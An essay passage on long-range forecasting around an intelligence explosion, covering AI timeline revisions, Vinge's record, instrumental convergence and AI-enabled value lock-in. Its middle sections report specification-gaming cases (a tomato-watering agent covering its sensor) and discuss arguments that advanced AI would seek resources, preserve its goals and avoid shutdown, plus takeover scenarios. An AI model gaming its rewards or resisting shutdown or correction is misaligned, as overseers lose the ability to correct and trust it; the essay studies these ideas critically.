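Some people foresaw the pace better. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of AI's near future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". The post's writer, Scott Alexander, is not a neutral judge, because he worked with Kokotajlo on the scenario it introduces. Kokotajlo's essay also covered only five years, and the tournament showed that careful people who were wrong about AI's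 speed far outnumbered equally careful people who were right.

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which revises its forecasts about every quarter. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier by August. The November update changed them much more, and all its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a great deal. Before that update, the author who expected such AI soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.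 They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, also moved its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026). In the 2023 survey of AI researchers cited earlier, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey.

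Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move a date earlier next quarter, they should move it now. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates therefore suggests that forecasters have been too slow to respond to the evidence, and that the true dates may be earlier still. But this run is short and not perfectly consistent, since the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later during 2025. The groups also read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

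The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work. He and the AI Futures Project differ partly because they chose different milestones, since machines could surpass every AI researcher years before they take over nursing and plumbing. They also disagree about the next two years.

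This disagreement matters a great deal for a ten-year forecast made in December 2026, which runs to the end of 2036. If the AI Futures Project is right, superhuman AI researchers will exist for nearly all of that period. If Erdil's median date is right, the period will end before machines have taken over all work, and existing forecasting methods might work for most of it.

### Vinge's own record

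Vinge made several forecasts that people can now grade. In the best known, from 1993, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. AI has surpassed the best human mathematicians on some famous problems, but not yet the best people at practically everything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. Vinge's forecast has neither succeeded nor failed, but it looks much better than it did ten years ago, and the AI Futures Project and Sentinel both expect it to succeed.

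Vinge did not say what probability he attached to being surprised, and his window was 25 years wide. He also had a good guide in the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate, accepted by most participants at a 1992 workshop, that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between about 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window is almost the same, so he was betting that the software would keep up with the hardware. I. J. Good had made a similar bet in 1965, writing that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to appear within the twentieth century, but none did. Vinge gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising AI within thirty years for thirty years.

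Vinge's most impressive forecast was about how people would make powerful software. In 1998, he described a future in which the singularity never comes because large programs keep failing. He suggested a law for it, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware became a thousand times more powerful, software would gain only three equal steps, one for each factor of ten. Vinge would bet on this future if programmers went on building systems by deterministic engineering. But if they began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal, or at least biological, terms.

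This is close to what happened. Engineers build a modern AI model as an artificial neural network, a structure loosely inspired by the brain, and adjust billions of numbers in it until it performs well, rather than writing out the rules it follows. Developers often say that they grow these models, which can give different answers to the same question. Vinge's timing was slightly early. His period ended in 2013, a year after a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but such networks became the most powerful general-purpose AI systems only later. He also predicted that people would accept something like an animal's unpredictability in life-critical systems if those systems were complex enough. Driverless taxis that rely on neural networks now carry passengers in several cities.

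The forecast was specific, few people shared it, and it came with a stated alternative. But Vinge offered it as a clue to whether a singularity was coming, and its accuracy about software does not prove that the clue works. Neural networks could have become the best way to build software even if progress stopped short of superhuman intelligence.

Vinge's record on unemployment is weaker so far. In 1993, he wrote that as the singularity approached, automation would replace higher and higher levels of work and finally cause the true technological unemployment that others had long predicted. In 1998, he explained that he meant persistent unemployment, not workers moving from one industry to another. Automation has reached higher-level work, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But if machines had made a large part of the workforce unnecessary, output per worker should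 also have risen greatly. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". Vinge expected this unemployment before the singularity but gave no date, so it could still appear.

Vinge was less accurate about the route to superhuman intelligence, since he expected intelligence amplification to be easier than AI. He hoped that teams of people and computers would outplay either alone at chess. They did for some years, until the programs became so strong that a human partner added little. People now work with AI assistants, which Vinge might have counted as amplification, but AI agents increasingly do whole tasks without human help.

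Vinge's sign that the singularity was *not* coming, a levelling-off in computer hardware, has also been useful. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly around 2005, but total computing power kept growing because engineers built chips that did many calculations at once. An observer at the time might have mistaken the slowdown in clock speeds for Vinge's sign.

These forecasts show that a well-informed person could foresee some important features of AI twenty or thirty years ahead. They are a counterexample to the broad claim that nobody can foresee new technology, but Vinge is a single example who attracts attention because AI has advanced, not a fair sample of the people who wrote about it in the 1990s. All of his forecasts that can be graded concern the approach to the singularity, and his theory implies that foresight should reach that far and then fail. Nobody can yet grade a forecast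 about what comes after the singularity, so his record is no evidence that foresight fails there.

### Whether AI could see further

Vinge's limit applies to forecasters with roughly the abilities people have now. If AI systems forecast better, people might use them to predict further ahead, even as events speed up.

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest run by a forecasting website and open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) treats as a statistical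 tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

These questions resolve within months, and the skills needed to answer them well may not help much over decades. A forecaster can do well on them by reading the news quickly, finding out how often similar events have happened and noticing small changes in the odds. This week's news is much less useful for predicting who will govern a country in 2050. As Popper pointed out, even a better forecaster cannot list discoveries that nobody has made yet, and AI may bring those discoveries sooner.

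In Tetlock's data, the nuclear specialists did better than others in the early years and lost accuracy more slowly afterwards, so short-range skill may be a sign of longer-range skill. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, apparently because much of the disagreement at that range was random error that cancels out. AI systems can easily produce thousands of forecasts to average, but copies of one model, or models trained on much the same text, are likely to share mistakes, which averaging would not remove.

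People will also need a reason to believe an AI system's long-range forecasts, especially surprising ones. The usual reason is a good record, and a record of ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years to build. Researchers could shorten the wait by training a model only on text written before, say, 1990 and asking it about 2015. They would have to make sure the training text contained nothing written later, and find enough old text to produce a capable model. Even a perfect result would cover only a period in which people made all the important decisions.

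## What could still be predicted after an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would not change the laws of physics, and several writers have proposed other things forecasters could still rely on. These include the effects of competition, aims that almost any mind would share, and the values of whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives. Contrary to Vinge, some of these writers argue that advanced AI could keep a society so stable that its far future would be easier to forecast than ours is now.

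### Limits that apply to every mind

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting from what would be impossible for any mind. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has found evidence that this can happen, so Nielsen thought faster-than-light signals were very probably impossible, even for a superintelligence. The limit also constrains governments, since one on Earth would have to wait at least eight years for a reply from the nearest star.

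Physicists can find such limits without discovering new physics. In 1982, two groups used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen thought people might still have a long way to go in working out what existing theories rule out.

Computer science sets limits too. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of a huge logic circuit from a short description of it. Theorists have proved that no program on a conventional computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen wrote that this also holds for quantum computers, though the standard proof doesn't cover them. Extra speed helps little with a problem this hard. If each extra symbol in the description doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle descriptions only about 20 symbols longer in the same time.

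A superintelligence might discover physics that people don't know, so some of these limits could be wrong. Even if they all hold, they help little in forecasting human affairs, because they mostly exclude futures that few forecasters took seriously and are compatible with democracy, dictatorship and human extinction. Under the scoring rule used earlier, excluding an outcome that a forecaster had given probability q lowers the penalty by −log₂(1 − q) bits. For a forecaster who had given faster-than-light travel a 1 percent chance, that is about 0.014 bits.

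### Competition between many minds

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 book review, Robin Hanson describes how competition between many evolving entities might eventually make the "fittest" values the most common. A forecaster would need to know which of these entities grow fastest, but wouldn't need to understand what any of them think.

Suppose 1 percent of a population of rival minds grows by 12 percent a year and the rest by 10 percent. The faster-growing minds will make up half the total after about 255 years and 99 percent after about 510. If the rates were ten times higher, at 120 and 100 percent, the faster-growing minds would reach half in about 48 years. Most forecasts hold for less time when change is faster, but this outcome would arrive sooner.

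The shift to farming is a rough historical example. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman note in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that farming led larger groups to live close together, which favored hierarchies and probably made people more willing to accept them. Someone who understood this at the time could have predicted that there would be kings, but not who they would be.

Selection of this kind requires many rivals, and Nick Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be many. A single dominant power could stop it by forbidding its subjects to compete. AI could also weaken selection where rivals remain. At present, a group's values affect how hard its members work and fight. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AI systems pursue any goal equally well, values will make much less difference to who wins. A group that wanted to build cathedrals could then grow as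 fast as one that wanted only to grow, at least until it started spending its wealth on building them.

Selection also predicts only which minds will become common, not what will happen to everyone else. In the 1998 discussion, Anders Sandberg offered one reason for optimism, the economic principle of comparative advantage. An advanced group can gain by trading with a less advanced one if each specializes. For example, a mind that is a thousand times better than a person at research but only ten times better at gardening can gain by doing research and paying the person to garden. This gives superhuman minds a reason to trade with people, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. If a machine can do the same gardening for a dollar a day, nobody needs to pay a person more than that. A strong enough group may also take what it wants instead of trading for it.

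### Aims that serve almost any goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. If its designers are competent, it will want what they meant it to want. If they make it by copying a human brain into software, it may inherit that person's motives. Even if nobody knows its final goal, it will probably want the things that help with almost any goal.

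A forecast that relies on competent design holds only if the designers succeed, and they have often failed in small ways. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program that its designers rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems learn more about what people mean. When he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everybody tumors to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model understood what people want, but weaker evidence about what a much more powerful system would do.

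Bostrom warned that copying a brain, or later improving the copy, could easily corrupt the original person's values.

Bostrom's third approach depends on what he called instrumental convergence, an idea he took partly from two papers that Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom's list contains survival, preservation of present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal and if it has more computers. Even a machine whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources so that it could keep recounting them, provided that the extra checks didn't set back any of its goals.

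Bostrom qualified this argument in several ways. An agent may not need more intelligence of its own, for instance if it has good advisers. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. Bostrom said that powerful rivals also complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understood. Even where the argument works, we can use it to predict a superintelligence's intermediate aims but not its actions, because the superintelligence may pursue those aims by methods that people would never think of.

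Critics object that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who forecasts that AI will disempower humanity has to show that it will pursue so much power, and care so little about the consequences, that people lose control for good.

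Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the idea mathematically in 2021. They proved that, in a certain class of problems, if you shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, at least as many shufflings favor the choice that keeps more outcomes within reach as favor the choice that keeps fewer. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle into any of three states. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, it will choose to shut down only a quarter of the time.

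Thorstad answers by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, which agents can never leave but where they can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three, the same reasoning gives a 97 percent chance that the agent will choose Dreamland. Either AI is very easy to make safe, or a sensible agent would see little difference among the 97 states, in which case counting them is little help in predicting what it will do. Forecasters who try to define ignorance about human extinction have a similar problem, because the probability they get depends on how they divide up the outcomes.

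Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also assumes that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, but reaches more limited conclusions. A machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and acquire resources, since that would delay the milk. Across the whole range of desires, Gallow finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward having more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. But the decisions he analyzes are abstract and include no options that resemble buying computers or building factories, so we can infer little from them about how useful those would be in practice.

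Nobody will choose an AI system's goals at random, so both the theorem and Gallow's results are indirect evidence about real systems. A forecaster would learn more by studying the goals that training produces. Even so, Gallow and Bostrom agree that agents tend to preserve their desires. If superhuman minds keep their goals, a forecaster who knew those goals at the start could infer a great deal about what comes later.

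### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom had already built a theory of the future around this possibility. *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom, 1997) begins with the thesis that all advanced civilizations approach the same final state, however they start out. It then describes an alternative in which a few final states are possible and early events determine which one occurs.

He illustrated it with a story he called "somewhat ludicrous." In every civilization like ours, one of two religions, A or B, appears with roughly equal probability. Its followers are so zealous and adaptable that they take over the world, using drugs and electrodes to win converts, and then begin to rebuild the cosmos to suit their faith. They might fill it with giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions praising their god. Nobody could say beforehand which religion would appear, but once A had appeared, an observer could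 predict the very distant future in outline, though the dates and details would still be uncertain.

Bostrom called a course of development a "track" if a civilization that starts along it is unlikely to leave it without some major outside event. His track hypothesis is that the future of a civilization like ours contains only one track or a small number of them. The argument for it has four steps:

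1. Better technology gives people more power to make the world fit their desires.
2. Greater intelligence helps them to foresee what using that power will do.
3. They can also reshape their desires to match their higher-order desires, meaning their desires about what to desire.
4. So if influential people share only a few such deep desires, civilization can end up in only a few states.

Bostrom suggested six candidates for these states. Civilization might maximize pleasure, deep or religious experience, reproduction, or practical goods such as safety and computing power. It might realize the average of what people today would want to want. It might also be annihilated, even if nobody wanted that. In *Re: After the Singularity*, a mailing-list post from July 1997, he wrote that the higher-order desires of influential people in the society that first builds superintelligence might determine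 everything that follows. In his 1998 reply to Vinge, he added that this assumes they don't make the serious mistake of creating a superintelligence with values they didn't intend.

Even if we knew the track, much would remain unknown, including which physical arrangement would best serve the winning value and what life in such a world would feel like. Bostrom accepted that future minds could be as incomprehensible to us in this last respect as we are to goldfish.

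The fourth step is the weakest, because people may have more than a few deep desires. Bostrom supposed that people who play golf do it for fun and would give it up if a machine could stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains without side effects. Many golfers would refuse, because they want to play golf, not just feel as though they had. If people value many particular things for their own sake, there could be very many possible final states.

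Compromise would also make the outcome harder to predict. If one of Bostrom's six outcomes wins completely and all are equally likely, identifying the winner takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. If six rival values instead share the world's resources, each receiving a whole number of tenths or nothing, there are 3,003 possible divisions. Identifying the right one takes about 11.6 bits if all are equally likely.

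### How AI could hold a society steady

The track hypothesis also requires the winning values to last, and in the past they rarely have. The Nazi regime, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, ended after twelve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to keep institutions and values stable for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call this lock-in and define it by its effect on forecasts. Before a feature of the world locks in, people are uncertain how it will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have a serious chance.

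In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. Nobody can tell where the ball will land while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot. Constant upheaval in the past is therefore weak evidence that it will continue forever. Both MacAskill and Finnveden's group describe several causes of past upheaval that advanced AI could remove.

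One cause is forgetting. People have to guess what the writers of an old constitution would have thought about a new problem. A future government could store an AI system that understands the constitution's purpose in detail, and consult a fresh copy whenever there is a dispute. MacAskill says this would be like asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. Digital storage can also be very reliable. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given place, and the errors are independent, a majority of the copies will be wrong there only about three times in a million. With five copies, the figure falls to about one in a hundred million. Keeping the copies in different places would also protect them against fires and earthquakes.

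Another cause is disloyalty. Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials who may change their minds, but could replace them with AI systems that share the regime's aims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI than from people. If some of these systems drifted from their original values, others could check, reset or outvote them.

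People also die, and their children often disagree with them. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and giving every post in the army and the Politburo to a copy. Rulers could also design new minds that approve of the regime, which would leave them little need for secret police. Finally, many governments have fallen because of neighbors or new inventions. A world government would have no neighbors, and a civilization that had already discovered nearly everything would rarely be surprised by new technology. Rival powers might be similarly stable if defense became so much easier than attack that none could conquer another, or if AI systems enforced treaties between them.

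Rulers wouldn't need all of this from the beginning. MacAskill suggests that a government that is secure for ten years could use the time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of falling in the first period, and that the risk halves with each later period. Its chance of never falling is

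0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk stayed at 10 percent per period, the government would certainly fall eventually, but it would have a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which together last 10,230 years.

### Doubts about lock-in

Hanson objects that immortality doesn't keep values fixed. Cities, clubs and companies can outlive their members, but their values can still change, and people change their minds as they age. Software can be copied perfectly but tends to stop working as everything around it changes. He also doubts that a single power will take over the world, which he thinks would require an extremely sudden jump in AI ability. He expects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years.

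Only the point about aliens leaves lock-in intact for planning, since nobody needs a forecast beyond a billion years. The comparison with companies is less convincing than it looks, because no company has been able to consult its founders a century later or replace its staff with copies of those founders. But an AI system that runs a society has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every source of this drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because a very cautious regime could stop its AI from thinking about philosophy, or even halt technological progress. Their argument also requires people to learn to give AI the values they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

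The historical evidence on aging is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so a regime would have to remove several causes of instability at once.

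Past institutions also haven't lasted long enough to show the reliability that lock-in requires. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs an annual risk of failure of about 7 in 10 million. MacAskill mentions the liberal values in the American constitution, which have lasted for more than 250 years. But an institution with an annual risk of 1 percent, more than ten thousand times too high, would still have about an 8 percent chance of lasting 250 years. The case for lock-in therefore depends almost entirely on reasoning about technology that doesn't exist yet. Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument in an essay on digital people, and later called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

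Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it will happen. MacAskill goes further and thinks that rulers who can entrench themselves will probably try. Even so, he expects events this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how good or bad the long-run future might be. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance, so it would shrink by about 18 percent. By this estimate, most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100.

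### Eight tracks or thirty choices

Lock-in could reduce the information needed to forecast the distant future. Suppose that history consists of thirty successive choices, each of which could go either way with equal probability, whatever happened before. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible histories, so identifying the right one takes 30 bits. Now suppose instead that an early struggle puts the world on one of eight equally likely tracks, after which nothing important changes. Identifying the track takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether the forecast is for the year 2200 or the year 100,000. A forecaster who has seen which track won needs no further information, whereas one who has seen the first three of the thirty choices still needs 27 bits.

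This comparison exaggerates the advantage because it includes every event in one world but only the outline in the other. A fairer test would use the same yes-or-no question in both, such as whether a particular party is in power. If the answer has a 10 percent chance of changing every decade, a forecaster who assumes today's answer will still hold in a century will be right 55 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per decade, the forecaster will be right 99.9 percent of the time.

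Forecasters in 2026 don't know which track history will take, so they still face all 3 bits of uncertainty. They can make conditional forecasts, for example that if a world government locks in democracy, there will probably be elections in the year 3000. Such forecasts don't show whether that government will ever exist, but they are useful because people who can predict roughly where each track leads have a reason to promote some tracks and oppose others.

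Lock-in would also upset the usual assumption that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. The years around the arrival of superintelligence, before the outcome is settled, could be the hardest to predict, and the centuries afterwards much easier. Vinge's claim of unpredictability would then hold for the years that matter most to people now alive but not for the distant future.

Competition and lock-in can't both be the main guide to the same period. Selection works best when many rivals are free to change, while lock-in is easiest under a single ruler or a permanent stalemate. A forecaster therefore has to predict how many independent powers will remain, and none of these arguments establishes that number.

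### What the tracks would mean for people

Some lasting arrangements would make much of human affairs predictable. If an AI-enforced constitution guaranteed free elections and basic rights, people could plan on having them for as long as the system worked. They could also expect a dictatorship enforced in the same way to continue. But MacAskill is mostly concerned with values that last, and a society can keep its values while nearly everything else changes. Knowing that a society will always be committed to personal liberty, for example, would not let a planner predict how many people there will be, where they will live or what work they will do.

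Other tracks involve people only incidentally. A civilization devoted to the greatest possible pleasure might decide that human bodies are an inefficient way to produce it. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with a goal unrelated to people, such as calculating pi, might treat them as potential threats or raw material. In these cases, a forecaster who knew the track could say something about whether people would survive, but there might be no human affairs left to forecast.

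Nielsen raised a third possibility in 1998, that superhuman minds might have little interest in what people care about. He noted that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superhuman minds left large parts of human life alone, those parts might remain "as predictable -- or as mercurial -- as before".

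## Planning for a human-scale future and the case for settling space

Vinge explained what his claim means for planners in a talk to the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco group that encourages people to think thousands of years ahead. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he wrote that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term thinking impractical if a singularity is coming. But the singularity might not happen, and then planning more than fifty years ahead could be very useful. In an announcement that Portigal quotes, he promised to present scenarios that lead to "a human-scale world with long time horizons" and to consider that world over ten or twenty thousand years. Minds with roughly today's human abilities would run such a world, and it would change at a pace they could follow.

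Vinge still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, so he was asking his audience to plan for a future he did not expect. That is sensible if plans would achieve a great deal in that future and nothing in the more likely one, even if the difference in likelihood is large.

### Whether to plan for a singularity too

The bet makes sense only if planners have almost no influence over a singularity. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a future without one, and that a year's work would raise the chance of a good outcome in that future by 1 percentage point. That work would raise the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.1 points. The same work would do more good directed at the singularity if it raised the chance of a good outcome there by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11 points. Vinge's conclusion therefore requires both that people cannot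 imagine life after the singularity and that, at these odds, their influence over how it turns out is less than a ninth of their influence over an ordinary future.

The flatworm comparison gives no reason to believe that. Flatworms had no control over how humans turned out, but under Vinge's own definition of the singularity, people create the superhuman minds or become them.

Nick Bostrom remarked that if the singularity were totally unpredictable, there would be no reason to try to steer it. Others in the 1998 discussion thought this claim of unpredictability was already doing harm. Anders Sandberg complained that many conversations stopped once somebody said that nobody can predict the world after the singularity, just as religious ones stop at "the Will of God". Robin Hanson said the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many smart people, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who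 scolded others for trying to think past it. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that if the transition is slow, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so."

These complaints are a reason to demand good evidence before accepting Vinge's claim, but they do not refute it, since an idea can discourage research and still be true. If people wrongly accept the claim, they may give up plans that would have worked, whereas wrongly rejecting it would waste only some effort.

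The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling thought the idea harmed the wider public as well. In a 2004 talk to the Long Now Foundation, which Brand summarized, he called the singularity "an end-of-history notion" and made fun of enthusiasts who saw no need to persuade voters or raise money because they believed a smooth curve on a graph meant they would soon be superhuman. He said that "the loss of the future is becoming acute", and that people need both a motivating vision of what comes next and an awareness that more will happen after that. Even if a singularity came, he expected people living after it to find most things banal and not to feel "post" anything. He also expected more singularities to follow, on different schedules.

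Sterling noted that the world was still intelligible in 2004, but this is no evidence against Vinge, who had not expected superhuman intelligence before 2005. Sterling also observed that computer networks had sped up wildly while water networks had not. Planners can apply this second point to a water main built to last eighty years. Laying it can be worthwhile even if a singularity is quite likely, because a city would lose part of the pipe's cost if a singularity made it useless, but would run short of water if it laid no pipe and the singularity never came.

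Vinge (2005) told an audience of programmers that a transition to the singularity lasting years might leave "time to plan, time to create good feeling with the new entities", but that it might also take only days or hours. He was not convinced that AI would exterminate people, because he thought it would be wise enough to keep them as a backup that can work without massive connectivity. After the 2007 talk, Stewart Brand asked how long the machines would be smart enough to kill everybody but not yet wise enough to keep them, and Vinge answered, "About four hours."

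Nobody can make or change plans in four hours, so in that case people would have to prepare beforehand. In 1998 Vinge gave the example of a very fast transition during an arms race, which he thought was one of the few really deadly possibilities. Two states, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good, would spy on each other and take growing risks in the final hours. Anyone who finds this plausible has a reason to prevent such a race years in advance, even without knowing what superhuman minds would do afterwards. Vinge sorted the possibilities "for planning purposes" into a fast transition, a slow one and none at all.

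### What cannot wait for superintelligence

A newer reason for putting off most plans is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over, and nothing else people prepared will matter. If it has the right goals, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can. So people need to work now only on giving it the right goals.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait for superintelligence. It makes little sense to spend more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon search far faster. But some dangers would come before superintelligence could help. A small group might use less capable AI to seize a country, and any superintelligence built later would belong to that group.

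Other preparations take years however clever the machines are, because officials serve fixed terms, people need time to learn about unfamiliar problems, and governments negotiate slowly. One example is autonomous weapons, on which MacAskill and Moorhouse say countries are now setting norms. In November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules for them and gave experts two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

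Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise now that if it gets superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose that the value of controlling a share s of the world's resources is √s, so that each extra bit is worth less than the one before. A guaranteed 20 percent is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of controlling everything has an expected value of only 0.2. The stronger side may also prefer to share, since a guaranteed 80 percent is worth about 0.89 and an 80 percent chance of controlling everything is worth 0.8. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to sign. Even an agreement made in advance would work only if the loser had some way to hold the winner to it.

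These are good reasons to plan for the years around a singularity, but they help much less with predicting how many schools a city will need in 2076. For that kind of question, Vinge's advice to concentrate on futures without a singularity is easier to defend.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge argued that if the singularity never came, it would be because people never learned "to do the software". Programmers would go on using ordinary engineering, and their attempts to exploit more powerful hardware would fail more and more spectacularly. Vinge pointed to expensive failures at the FBI, the American tax service and air traffic control. He noted that human flight controllers occasionally steer two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.

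After enough failures, customers would stop asking for faster computers that nobody could use properly. Manufacturers would slow down, and the steady improvement of chips would end even though physics allowed more. Research on materials would then stagnate for lack of better computers, and strong AI would never arrive. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage would be the last to stop improving, so people would have wonderful audio-visual entertainment and enormous databases without the software to use them well. Vinge called these years the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around old people's homes and asking where the singularity is.

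He saw one possible comfort in this, which was that if progress slowed, people might begin to catch up on the insights they had missed. His friend Steve Edelson had proposed a law that the number of important insights people miss grows exponentially, because knowledge piles up faster than anyone can absorb it.

The events of 2025 and 2026 contradict nearly every step. Developers turned to the less deterministic methods that Vinge named in 1998 as a sign of a coming singularity. The resulting AI systems keep improving as companies give them more computing power, and demand for hardware has not fallen. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026.

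So software did not stall at the point Vinge's scenario required. It could still stall later, leaving machines that are better than people at mathematics and programming without being better at practically everything. Investors might also lose patience, since large productivity gains have yet to appear. Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, so the aging technologists in Vinge's scenario could still be disappointed.

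A human-scale future doesn't require bad software, because people might choose to stop before creating superhuman minds. Sterling suggested a Nobel Prize for scientists who hold back dangerous research. He also suggested a grimmer route, in which a new technology destroys a few cities and a world government then suppresses it. A nuclear war could have the same effect unintentionally, as Vinge joked in 1983. Vinge's three scenarios require only that superhuman minds don't appear, so they remain worth considering even though his main explanation for that absence looks much weaker.

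### War, a golden age and the wheel

Vinge drew each scenario on a graph with no time axis, plotting the most powerful single energy source people controlled against population. The graph covered about 50,000 years into the past and the future. The line began with fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts, passed through a billion people and the one-megawatt steam engine, and rose to the 13-gigawatt power plants of his day. At this scale even the Black Death barely showed, and humans seemed "a steady sort". Vinge was not sure whether to believe that or to conclude that people had not yet seen the whole story.

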